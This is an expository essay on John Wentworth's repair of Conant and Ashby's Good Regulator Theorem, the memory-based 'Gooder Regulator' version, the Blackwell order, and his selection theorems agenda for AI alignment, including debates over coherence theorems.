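# John Wentworth's "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem" and the selection theorems agenda

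## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970, and what Wentworth says is wrong with it

The Good Regulator Theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome under control, such as an autopilot, a control tower or a brain. Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, published the theorem in a 1970 paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Engineers already built models of the things they wanted to control. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that this was necessary, and they extended the claim to neuroscience, writing that "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

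Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The philosopher Imran Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite it as proof that a capable agent needs an internal model of its world. AI alignment researchers are interested in this claim because, if it holds, a well-trained neural network presumably contains such a model too.

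In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, posted on LessWrong in February 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that Conant and Ashby had proved something much weaker than their paper's title claims. He also proved a replacement theorem, in which a regulator must store what it has learned because its memory is limited. Later that year he used it as an example in a research programme he named selection theorems.

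### The setup

The proof has three variables. S is the system state, the part of the world that the regulator does not choose. R is the regulator's action (the letter also names the regulator itself). Z is the outcome, which S and R determine through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R, S). In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter firing at a pheasant, S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. The state varies at random with fixed probabilities P(S). The proof treats a regulator as just a conditional distribution P(R|S), which gives the chance of each action in each state.

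They consider several meanings of "good". They begin with a set G of good outcomes that the regulator has to hit, mention small root-mean-square error as an alternative, and then settle on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely, and 3 bits when eight are. Conant and Ashby prefer entropy because it also works when outcomes are categories with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is then optimal if its P(R|S) makes H(Z) as small as possible.

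This description covers only inputs and outputs. Two pocket calculators can give identical answers even if one multiplies and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. A behavioural result concerns only which outputs follow from which inputs, so it applies to both calculators or to neither. A structural result concerns what a system must contain inside, so it could apply to one and not the other. The proof doesn't consider the inside of the regulator, so its conclusion can only be behavioural, even though "must be a model" sounds structural.

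### The theorem and its proof

In modern terms, the theorem is that if a regulator minimises H(Z) and contains no needless randomness, then R is a deterministic function of S. That is, R = h(S) for some mapping h, so the regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

Most of the work lies in a lemma about randomness that affects the outcome. Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, a and b. Let a be at least as probable as b overall, counting all states together. Now change the regulator slightly, so that in state s it takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less. The probability of a rises from p(a) to p(a) + δ, and the probability of b falls by the same δ. As δ grows, entropy changes at the rate

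dH/dδ = log₂ [(p(b) − δ) / (p(a) + δ)]

which is negative for every δ above zero. The new regulator has lower entropy than the old one, so the old one was not optimal. It follows that all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome.

That still permits harmless randomness. If r₁ and r₂ produce the same outcome in state s, a regulator can choose between them at random without raising the entropy H(Z). Conant and Ashby deal with this case by appealing to simplicity. Giving one of the equivalent actions probability 1 in each state leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the regulator a deterministic mapping from states to actions. They describe optimal regulators that keep the randomness as "unnecessarily complex".

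*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* includes a small example with three equally likely states. In states s₂ and s₃ the regulator already secures outcome z₁. In state s₁, action r₁ leads to z₁ and action r₂ leads to z₃. Everything depends on what the regulator does in s₁:

| Action in state s₁ | P(z₁) | P(z₃) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between r₁ and r₂ | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
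| Always r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always r₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |

The regulator that tosses a coin does worse than the one that always takes r₁, as the lemma requires, but better than the one that always takes r₂. Entropy falls when probability shifts towards the outcome that is already more likely, so making a regulator deterministic does not always lower it. In s₂, actions r₂ and r₃ both give z₁, so a regulator that tosses a coin between them still reaches 0 bits, and only the appeal to simplicity excludes it.

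### What the proof leaves unproved

The word "every" in the title overstates the result. Directly after the proof, Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and add that all of those are needlessly complex. Thobani's more careful version is that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a function of S. He also doubts that a noise-free regulator is necessarily simple, since a device without noise can be harder to build than one with some. That seems fair, because "simplest" in the proof describes the distribution P(R|S), not the number of parts in a device.

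Wentworth objects to the word "model". He calls the paper's title and abstract "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a math paper. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about it. The proof shows only that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves the same as one that first works out S and then picks its action from S alone. It doesn't show whether the regulator actually works out S internally.

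He calls the theorem's notion of a model "rather silly". Under that notion, R models S whenever R is a function of S, so a regulator that just copies its input to its output counts as a model of a system of any complexity. A regulator that ignores the system can also count. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. The simplest optimal putter stays at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant is a deterministic function of anything, so the putter counts as a model of the hole's location.

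Conant and Ashby anticipated some of this. They spend several pages on rival definitions of isomorphism (a structure-preserving match between two systems) and remark that, with so many available, one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. They adopt a definition that requires a mapping h from the system's response to each input to the regulator's response to the same input. Their abstract uses the word "isomorphic", but they do not require h to be reversible, as a mathematician normally would before using that word. If h is irreversible, the regulator's actions can discard most or all of the information about the system.

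Wentworth's other complaint is that the regulator in the proof sees the state directly. He reads the problem as choosing an action based on an observation X, which may reveal only part of the state. But the mathematics uses P(R|S), in which the regulator receives the state S itself, and Conant and Ashby do not point out that they have changed the problem. A regulator that receives S directly has no need to reconstruct it, so the theorem cannot be evidence that regulators do. The conclusion can also fail when observations are noisy. If the same state can produce different readings, a regulator that responds sensibly to its readings will act differently in the same state, and R is no longer a function of S.

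Other readers had trouble with the paper before Wentworth did. In a 2016 blog post, the mathematician John Baez wrote that he got stuck because Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not state their hypotheses and conclusion clearly. He guessed at the core of the theorem and stated his own version.

### Whether low entropy is good

Wentworth treats the entropy criterion as a matter of taste, less familiar to his readers than expected utility but not a flaw. A commenter under his post thought it was a serious flaw, and gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds on some days and fails on others, so its outcomes vary. A regulator that does nothing gets garbage every day, so its outcome is perfectly predictable and has lower entropy, and Conant and Ashby would have to call it good. The commenter added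 that Conant and Ashby introduce regulation with a set of good outcomes and then drop that set without saying so.

Another commenter replied that "good regulator" here means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby explicitly define success as minimal H(Z). This is a correct reading of the paper, but it removes most of what makes the title interesting, because a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F would count as a good regulator.

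Wentworth defended the criterion differently, arguing that any expected utility maximisation problem can be turned into an entropy minimisation problem. He took a utility U with an upper bound and subtracted a constant so that it was always negative. He then attached coin flips with −U bits of entropy to each outcome, using as many fair coins as the whole part of −U and one biased coin for the remainder. For example, an outcome with utility −2.5 gets two fair coins and one biased coin with half a bit of entropy. Worse outcomes then come with more randomness, so a regulator that minimises entropy should steer away from them.

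A further commenter worked through the algebra and found a term missing. The total entropy is the entropy of the coins plus the entropy of which outcome occurs, and the construction accounts only for the coins. Suppose one policy always yields a utility of −1.5, while another yields −1 or −1.8 with equal chance. The second policy has the better average, −1.4. Its coins carry 1.4 bits on average, but the uncertainty about which outcome occurs adds a full bit, for a total of 2.4 bits against 1.5 for the first policy. Minimising entropy would select the worse one. The commenter's correction gives each outcome z coins with entropy −U′(z), where

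U′(z) = m·U(z) − log₂ p(z) + c

for constants m > 0 and c. The logarithm cancels the extra entropy, and minimising the total then does maximise expected utility. The fix has an odd feature, which the commenter pointed out: the adjusted utility of an outcome depends on its probability, and that probability is the very thing the regulator is influencing.

With the corrected construction, entropy can stand in for utility in a suitably modified problem, but the garbage objection still holds against the 1970 theorem as published. Conant and Ashby's proof requires that R and S determine the outcome and that the regulator sees all of S, whereas the coins add randomness to the outcome that the regulator cannot see in advance. Wentworth agreed that their proof does not work with his construction.

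### The thermostat

The thermostat, the usual example of a regulator, may not fit the theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses it as the standard case, with S as the outside temperature, R as the thermostat's action and Z as the room temperature. In the comments, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat measures Z rather than S, compares it with the setting, and switches the heat on or off. He thinks every real control system senses the variable it controls, and regards control without such sensing as almost a contradiction in terms. Good control also does not seem to require a model. Kennaway pointed to a commercial precision temperature controller that senses only the actual temperature, and found no sign of a model in its manual.

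The explainer's author answered that the loop can be unrolled in time, so that the temperature at one moment influences the thermostat's next action, which influences the temperature after that. Kennaway was not persuaded, because time in a room is continuous and the unrolled diagram has no natural end. Another commenter noted that the unrolled version still lacks an arrow from S to R, because the controller responds to the previous outcome. Others conceded the point about the thermostat but offered examples of machines that do not measure their results, such as a dishwasher, or a robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns. In Kennaway's view, that robot controls its estimate, and its true position can drift away from it.

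Conant and Ashby had discussed this kind of regulation, under the name "error-controlled". In their example, one centre in a cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools. Because the blood has to cool first, some variation in the outcome always remains. The cow's skin also senses cold air directly, so the animal starts to warm itself before its blood temperature drops. They call this second type "cause-controlled", judge it superior because it can in principle bring H(Z) to zero, and mostly have it in mind from then on. Kennaway objects that cause control is impractical. A heating system that ignored the room's temperature would need to know the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater and the number of people and pets giving off warmth, and would save only the cost of a thermometer. Cause control is better if the regulator has perfect information about the causes, which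 the 1970 proof assumes.

Wentworth added in a comment under his own post that Conant and Ashby leave the regulator's inputs open so that the theorem can cover many arrangements, but that the theorem is trivial in some of them, such as feedback control. For example, if S is the temperature now and Z is the temperature a moment later, "R is a function of S" means only that the heating switch depends on the thermometer.

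Critics often call the theorem trivial. In his post, Wentworth calls its notion of a model silly and the summary misleading, but he doesn't call the theorem trivial. In August 2022, another LessWrong writer judged the main theorem correct but trivial, and the conclusion that optimal action requires a model false. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at Conant's old university reports asking a teacher about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. The teacher said it was trivial, and that this was probably why nobody knew it. The student thought much the same of regulator theorems in general. A commenter there, evidently Wentworth since he mentions "my own version", fully agrees about the original theorem and at least partly agrees about the replacement.

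## How Wentworth's repaired theorem works

To repair the theorem, Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation instead of the state itself, then replaces entropy with expected utility, and finally adds a memory to the regulator. Only the version with a memory leads to a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure.

### A regulator that sees only an observation

In the simplest repair, the regulator receives the observation X and never sees S directly. Wentworth first assumes that X contains enough information to work out S exactly, as a photograph of a chessboard shows the position of the pieces. The 1970 proof then still works, and the output of an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is a function of S. He thinks Conant and Ashby probably intended this version. The conclusion is no longer trivial, because X can include information unrelated to S. For example, two photographs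 of the same position in different light must lead to the same move.

### Expected utility and uncertain observations

Most observations leave S uncertain. To cover them, Wentworth switches from entropy to expected utility, which he finds simpler and more intuitive. Given an observation x, the regulator picks the action r with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s|x) · Σ_z P(z|r, s) · u(z)

where u(z) is the utility of outcome z. The observation enters this formula only through P(s|x), the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the observation. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem. If a dark cloud and a falling barometer each mean a 70% chance of rain, an umbrella is worth the same in both cases.

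When several actions are equally good, a regulator could choose one for the cloud and another for the barometer. Wentworth excludes this as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby excluded harmless randomness. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the posterior. If X determines S, the posterior puts all its probability on one state, and the action is again a function of S.

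The theorem is still a behavioural result. The regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior, discarded X and chosen from the posterior alone, but a lookup table from X to R could produce the same behaviour.

Wentworth was not sure whether the result also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility one observation at a time. Entropy depends on the whole spread of outcomes, so the best action on cloudy days may depend on what the regulator does on clear ones. In January 2025 Alfred Harwood, who also wrote the 2024 explainer, proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold. Suppose that after some observation a regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Its overall outcome distribution is a mixture of A, the distribution it would get by always taking r₁ there, and B, the one it would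 get by always taking r₂. Entropy is concave, which means that

H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

with equality only if A and B are the same (or q is 0 or 1). So unless the two actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes, sticking to one of them gives lower entropy than mixing. The same reasoning covers a regulator that responds differently to two observations with the same posterior.

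Harwood also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted, which the 1970 proof did not. He states that his result concerns only inputs and outputs. When a commenter asked for a practical example, he answered that the setup is a toy model and that he had wanted to settle an unresolved point in Wentworth's post.

### Adding a memory

Wentworth's main theorem, which others have named the Gooder Regulator Theorem, puts a memory inside the regulator. Events happen in this order:

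1. The observation X arrives.
2. The regulator computes a summary M from X, stores it, and loses X.
3. A later input Y arrives and settles which decision problem the regulator faces.
4. The regulator chooses R using only M and Y. The outcome depends on R, S and Y.

In Wentworth's formulas, Y only selects the problem, or in his words "chooses which game" the regulator will play. Y is independent of X and S, so it provides no evidence about the state.

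Wentworth explained the intuition in an earlier post, using the example of cars that photograph the streets of New York every few feet. Someone who will later have to answer questions about distances and routes, without knowing in advance which ones, could store a street map instead of all the photographs. The map takes up far less space and is just as useful for answering them.

The theorem has four conditions:

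- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to keep what it needs from X until Y arrives.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The set of problems is rich enough. For any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best choice differs.

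Under these conditions, M has the same value for two observations exactly when they give the same posterior. The proof assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values. For simplicity, it also assumes that each observation has only one optimal strategy, where a strategy specifies an action for every value of Y.

If two observations, x and x′, have the same posterior, the regulator faces the same maximisation problem after either one, whatever Y turns out to be, so the best strategy is the same. Merging x and x′ into a single value of M therefore lowers the entropy of M without reducing performance, so a minimal M merges them.

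Suppose that x and x′ have different posteriors. By the richness condition, there is some value of Y for which the best choice after x differs from the best choice after x′. When Y arrives, the regulator's only record of what it saw is M. If M were the same for x and x′, the regulator would act the same way in both cases and would be wrong in at least one. So an optimal regulator must have different values of M for x and x′.

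Costly storage is what forces M to merge observations, and the variety of problems is what forces it to separate them.

### An example with two bets

Let X have four equally likely values, and let S be either 0 or 1. The regulator can buy a bet that pays 1 if S = 1, and Y determines whether the price is 0.5 or 0.75. The regulator maximizes expected profit, so it buys whenever the probability that S = 1 is above the price.

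| Observation | P(S=1 given X) | At price 0.5 | At price 0.75 | Minimal M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | decline | decline | a |
| x₂ | 0.2 | decline | decline | a |
| x₃ | 0.6 | buy | decline | b |
| x₄ | 0.9 | buy | buy | c |

Keeping X whole takes 2 bits. If the price is always 0.5, M only has to indicate whether to buy, so the minimal M takes 1 bit and merges 0.6 with 0.9. If both prices are possible, M must also separate 0.6 from 0.9. It then has three labels, one for each distinct posterior, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which comes to 1.5 bits.

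Wentworth says the conclusion still holds when several strategies are optimal, but he leaves out the details. If the higher price were 0.6 instead of 0.75, a regulator that saw x₃ would be indifferent between buying and not buying at that price. It could then buy, following the same strategy as after x₄, and a minimal M would merge x₃ and x₄. To handle ties, the richness condition has to require some problem in which no single choice is best under both posteriors.

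### What happens without each condition

If the two prices come up equally often, an optimal regulator makes an average profit of 0.081 per offer. A suboptimal regulator that remembers only whether it saw x₄ makes 0.069, about 85% as much, with an M of 0.81 bits instead of 1.5. Its memory merges the posteriors 0.6 and 0.2, but it loses only the chance to buy at 0.5 after seeing x₃. So a regulator can perform well even if its memory doesn't separate quite different posteriors.

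If X and Y arrive together, the regulator can choose an action directly from both and doesn't need M. If Y arrives before X, the regulator can choose as soon as it sees X and store only that choice.

If M doesn't have to be small, it can be a raw copy of X. The regulator still has all the information it needs, but M distinguishes x₁ from x₂ even though they have the same implications for S. In the street example, this means keeping all the photographs without drawing the map.

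Without a rich set of problems, M can leave out part of the posterior, as it does when the price is always 0.5. But one problem can be enough if it offers enough actions. Suppose the regulator must announce a probability r that S = 1, and receives a penalty of (r − S)². Its best announcement is the posterior itself, so any difference in the posterior changes the best action. However, M can then be the announcement, which the regulator works out before the question arrives. A commenter who summarised the theorem similarly said that new input at the later stage usually matters because without it M could hardcode the answers.

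A penalty on storage also differs from a fixed limit on memory. In Wentworth's theorem the regulator always gets as much memory as optimal decisions require, and only then minimises what it stores. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, considers regulators with less memory than that. In one of its examples, an agent sees a position on a grid of three rows and four columns. It can then name the row, for a reward of 4 if correct, or the column, for a reward of 5. With room for three labels, the agent does best to store the row and get 4 every time. If it stored the column instead, it would be right only three times in four, for an average of 3.75. With room for four labels, it stores the column and gets 5 every time. The row and the column share no information, so one extra label completely changes what the agent remembers. A theorem that assumes sufficient memory is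 therefore a poor guide to what a regulator stores when it has slightly too little.

### Whether M is a model

Wentworth concludes that M is "isomorphic" to the posterior, and that it "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". Isomorphic here means that the values of M and the possible posteriors match one to one, as they do in the betting example. But a, b and c are only labels that don't contain the numbers 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If the posteriors had been 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the minimal M would have been the same, and so would every choice at both prices.

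A commenter under Wentworth's post objected that M alone does not reveal the posterior, because although M and the posterior sort the observations into the same groups, many different systems produce those groups. The commenter argued that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior, since one can recover the posterior from M together with the regulator's optimal strategies. *Natural Abstraction*, in which the commenter developed this argument, adds that the regulator must be able to choose optimally for any utility function.

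With only the two bets, the regulator's choices when M = b show that the posterior lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If Y could offer any price from 0 to 1, the regulator would buy at every price below 0.6 and decline at every price above it, so an observer could read off the posterior from the price where it switches. The richness condition is weaker and guarantees that the regulator distinguishes the posteriors, but not that anyone could work out what they are.

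The regulator has to get the label b from X, because only X shows which case it is in. The fact that b means a 60% chance can be built into the part of the regulator that reads M before any observation arrives. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post had made the related point that posteriors in general depend on prior probabilities, which are not in the data. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

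The regulator may not store the number 0.6 anywhere. The label b could just as well mean "buy at 0.5, decline at 0.75". Under the theorem's conditions, the values of M match both the posteriors and the regulator's strategies one to one, so they could be beliefs or instructions. Instructions seem the more natural reading when there are only two bets. But a list of instructions for thousands of possible bets would be very long, while a probability would still be short, which is some reason to expect beliefs in practice. The theorem measures only the entropy of M, which is 1.5 bits in the example on either reading.

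The commenter seems right. Wentworth's wording is accurate for someone who already knows the system and can look up which posterior each label stands for, but "model" suggests something a person could study to learn about the system. Wentworth wanted more than this theorem provides. In the comments, he called the theorem a side project within a search for conditions under which a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment.

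### The Blackwell order

The same commenter connected the theorem to one from the early 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives a modern statement of Blackwell's theorem. An information source P gives every Bayesian decision maker at least as much expected utility as a source Q, in every decision problem, if and only if Q is a garbling of P. Garbling P means merging its signals or adding noise to them, without using any further information about the state. This ranking of sources is called the Blackwell order.

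In the betting example, a memory that merges 0.6 with 0.9 is a garbling of the three-label M, so it ranks below M. The raw observation X is also a garbling of M with respect to S. Someone who has the label a can toss a coin to choose between x₁ and x₂, and the result has the same statistical relationship to S as the real X. X and M therefore rank equally as sources of information about S, although X takes half a bit more to store. *Natural Abstraction* uses these terms to restate the Gooder Regulator Theorem as a result about the smallest summary that ranks at least as high as all the others.

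Many pairs of sources have no ranking in the Blackwell order. A memory that merges 0.6 with 0.9 earns an average of 0.125 when the price is 0.5 and nothing when it is 0.75. A memory that only singles out x₄ earns 0.1 at the first price and 0.0375 at the second. Each memory is better for one of the bets, even though the first carries more information about S (0.23 bits against 0.19). Both have two labels, which is too few to separate the three distinct posteriors. *Natural Abstraction* argues that, in general, when a memory is too small to separate all the posteriors, different utility functions favour different summaries of the same size.

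## The selection theorems agenda and the theorem's place in it

The Gooder Regulator Theorem describes a regulator that already makes optimal decisions with the smallest possible memory, but it doesn't explain why such a regulator would exist. Wentworth turned to that question in *Selection Theorems*, the first of three posts from September and October 2021. He defines a selection theorem as a result about what kinds of agent a selection process favours in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition for profit.

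Wentworth thought several selection theorems already existed, all with gaps, and wanted other people to find more. He suggested starting from the observation that animals which stay in one place usually don't develop brains, and asked whether someone could turn it into a general theorem about agents. He also suggested taking an existing theorem "with a giant gaping hole" and fixing it, which is how he described his own work on Conant and Ashby's theorem.

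### Type signatures

In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out. Wentworth wants the same for agents, and breaks it into three questions:

- Representation: what are the agent's main components, and what mathematical objects can stand for them? A goal might be a utility function, for example.
- Interfaces: what does each component take in and give out? A utility function could apply to the outcomes of bets, to states of the whole world, or to things in the agent's own picture of the world.
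- Embedding: how do these abstract components relate to the neurons, molecules or circuits that make up the agent?

In the third post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he sketches an agent's overall form as (A → B) → A, which he takes from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. A stands for actions and B for outcomes. The part in brackets is a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and the agent takes that model as input and returns an action.

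Charlie Steiner, a regular commenter on alignment posts, doubted that agents have one correct type signature. Someone could model human beliefs as propositions for one purpose and as probabilities for another. Steiner expected people to choose by what they want from the model, such as being able to compare two models' ratings of the same possible future. Wentworth replied that the system being modeled limits the choice. If a forecast has two separate peaks, summarizing it as one best estimate with a margin of error will mislead readers. This shows that some representations are bad, but several good ones could remain, and people would still have to choose between them by Steiner's criterion.

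DragonGod called selection theorems the most promising paradigm of their kind but thought "agent" was too narrow a category. Large language models that haven't been fine-tuned are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might not apply to them. DragonGod would prefer theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces.

### What the theorems were for

Wentworth expected that good enough theorems of this kind would nearly solve "the hardest parts of alignment". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for his newsletter, asked how. He could imagine a theorem showing that alignment happens by default, but couldn't see how one would lead to a solution if it doesn't.

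Wentworth answered that the main benefit would be working out what human values are. An AI can't infer people's values from their behaviour without some assumptions about how values produce behaviour, and he considered some of the standard assumptions wrong, including utility functions. Evolution produced human values, so theorems about what evolution favours could supply better assumptions. He also hoped to learn what to look for inside trained systems, since he thought nobody could yet say. If training can produce a network that contains an agent with its own goals, researchers need to know when this is likely and what such an agent's internal structure looks like.

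Shah had earlier argued that coherence arguments alone don't show that an AI will pursue goals. He still thought the programme more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed, though he was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI. He said a coherence argument needs a further assumption, such as that there is a money-like resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Wentworth agreed that the existing theorems have serious problems of this sort, and thought these problems were the main reason the theorems fail for humans.

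### Three theorems in the scheme

Wentworth's second post applies the scheme to existing results. In the Gooder Regulator Theorem, selection favours good outcomes and a small memory M. The representation is a probability distribution, its interfaces are the observations that update it and the system states it covers, and the embedding comes from the diagram of what influences what. That diagram already contains a separate memory, which the theorem justifies calling a model. Wentworth concludes that the system contains "an explicit Bayesian world model", but "explicit" is too strong because M may hold only labels.

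Wentworth reads the coherence theorems as showing that an agent either maximises expected utility or follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would do better by the agent's own standards. Here the representation is a utility function and a probability distribution, both over the outcomes of bets. The embedding is only behavioural, in that the agent acts as if it had these components, but the theorems don't show where they are or whether they exist separately.

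The Kelly criterion concerns a gambler who makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. With a 60% chance of winning at even odds, that means staking 20% of wealth each time, for growth of about 2% per bet. Staking everything each time gives a higher average wealth, but the first loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Wentworth likes this result because it is directly about selection. It gives a reason to expect that the gamblers who survive and grow rich behave as if they wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, but no reason why anyone should want to.

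### From optimal to selected

Wentworth counts the Gooder Regulator Theorem and the coherence theorems as selection theorems, although selection appears in neither, because a theorem about optimal agents, or about most optimal agents, is relevant to what selection will favour. If every strategy of some type loses to another strategy, selection should favour the winner, all else being equal. This holds only if the winning strategy is available, the selection process can find it, and the real situation matches the theorem's assumptions.

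A further difficulty is that the Gooder Regulator Theorem puts optimal decisions first and minimal memory second, whereas for an animal the burden of a brain and the benefit of better decisions are both measured in offspring, so one can be traded against the other. In the earlier example with two bets, if storing a bit lowers the payoff by more than about 0.018 per offer, the cruder regulator that remembers only whether it saw x₄ does better overall and selection favours it, even though its memory merges different posteriors.

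Some results deal with the learning process. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors offered a paper she had written with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. They took learning algorithms designed for settings where only the action matters, and proved results about how they behave when the environment also responds to the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. Wentworth called it "definitely a selection theorem".

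Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, analysed how someone might prove, apply or refute selection theorems. Shimi observed that the existing theorems establish only behavioural conditions, while Wentworth wants structural ones. Shimi classed the Gooder Regulator Theorem as behavioural, describing it as a result about what an agent must be able to remember. That classification is fair if the separate memory counts as an assumption, but the theorem does restrict what that memory contains.

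Shimi also argued that structural theorems can only be probabilistic, because selection might always find some odd agent that performs well without the expected structure. This makes the theorems testable, because a critic could show that the selection process easily finds many agents without the structure, or that actual training differs from the theorem's process in ways that change the result.

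### The artificial bottleneck

Wentworth raised his own reservation about the regulator theorem while discussing an argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The argument is about why training might produce systems that themselves search for good actions. Finding one good strategy among 1,024 takes ten halvings of the possibilities, or ten bits of optimisation. Training can do some of this work, and the trained system can do the rest when it runs. Choices fixed during training have to suit every environment the system might meet, but later choices can depend on what the system has observed. The more environments vary, the more useful it is to leave the search to the system.

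The Gooder Regulator Theorem captures part of this, because its regulator has to wait for Y before deciding. But it relies on what Wentworth calls a "somewhat-artificial information bottleneck", in which the setup stipulates that the regulator loses X and keeps only M. The theorem also includes no selection process, and a full version of the argument would have to show that selection produces a system with such a memory.

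### Broad and robust optima

For that reason he expected the most important new theorems to concern the kinds of optimum that real selection processes find. At a broad optimum, small changes to the parameters, such as most single mutations, reduce performance only slightly. If everything near an excellent design works badly, neither evolution nor gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, can reach it. A robust optimum still works after a small permanent change in the environment. Selection tests designs in only a limited sample of situations, so he expected it to favour robust ones.

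He thought both properties would favour modularity, meaning that a system consists of parts that interact only through narrow channels. A theorem about modularity could then lead to theorems about whether agents keep their world models separate from their goals. For robustness, he cited simulations in which modular systems evolve when the goals vary in a modular way.

Wentworth offered some arguments about breadth that he called hand-wavy. Suppose hundreds of genes shape a gland that affects the rest of the body only through the level of one hormone. Many combinations of changes to those genes will leave the hormone level unchanged, so the design tolerates a lot of mutation.

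Another argument is mathematical. The second derivatives of performance f describe how quickly it falls off around a peak, and researchers often measure the width of the peak by the determinant of their matrix. For two parameters, this is

f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂²

where f₁₂ measures how strongly the parameters interact. Wentworth points out that the determinant shrinks as the interaction grows, and concludes that peaks are broadest when interactions are weak. This seems to be backwards. The area of the near-optimal region is proportional to one divided by the square root of the determinant, so a smaller determinant means a broader peak. If f₁₁ and f₂₂ are both −1, raising f₁₂ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.19 and makes the region about 2.3 times as large. The region gets narrower in one direction but stretches by more in another. The gland argument doesn't depend on this calculation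 and still stands.

Steiner objected that modular body plans may have evolved because they let a small mutation make a large and possibly useful change, such as adding an entire body segment. In that case, evolution would have favoured modules for making change easier rather than for softening its effects.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the coherence theorems cited in arguments about AI risk exist. Those arguments need a theorem that any agent which can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and Thornley argues that none of the usual candidates shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from four axioms about preferences and isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets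 that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Someone who prefers neither in both cases could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Shah accepted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but found the definition odd and thought that leaving completeness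 out of informal summaries was mostly harmless.

Wentworth had once used incomplete preferences himself. Economists have shown that an ideal financial market need not have a utility function, although the coherence theorems imply that it should, since nobody can reliably extract money from it. Wentworth explained in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that this is because the rate at which a market will exchange Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders hold the wealth, and therefore on past trades. In 2019 he concluded that a committee of utility maximisers, or subagents, is a better model of such systems, and in 2021 he listed this among the selection theorems.

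In 2023 he withdrew the argument. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had convinced him that the members of such a committee would make contracts with each other. With David Lorell, his collaborator, he worked through an example in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where the two of them share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
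| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can agree in advance that each will give up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that anchovy remains as likely as before, the only effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable and that the group will tend to become a single utility maximiser.

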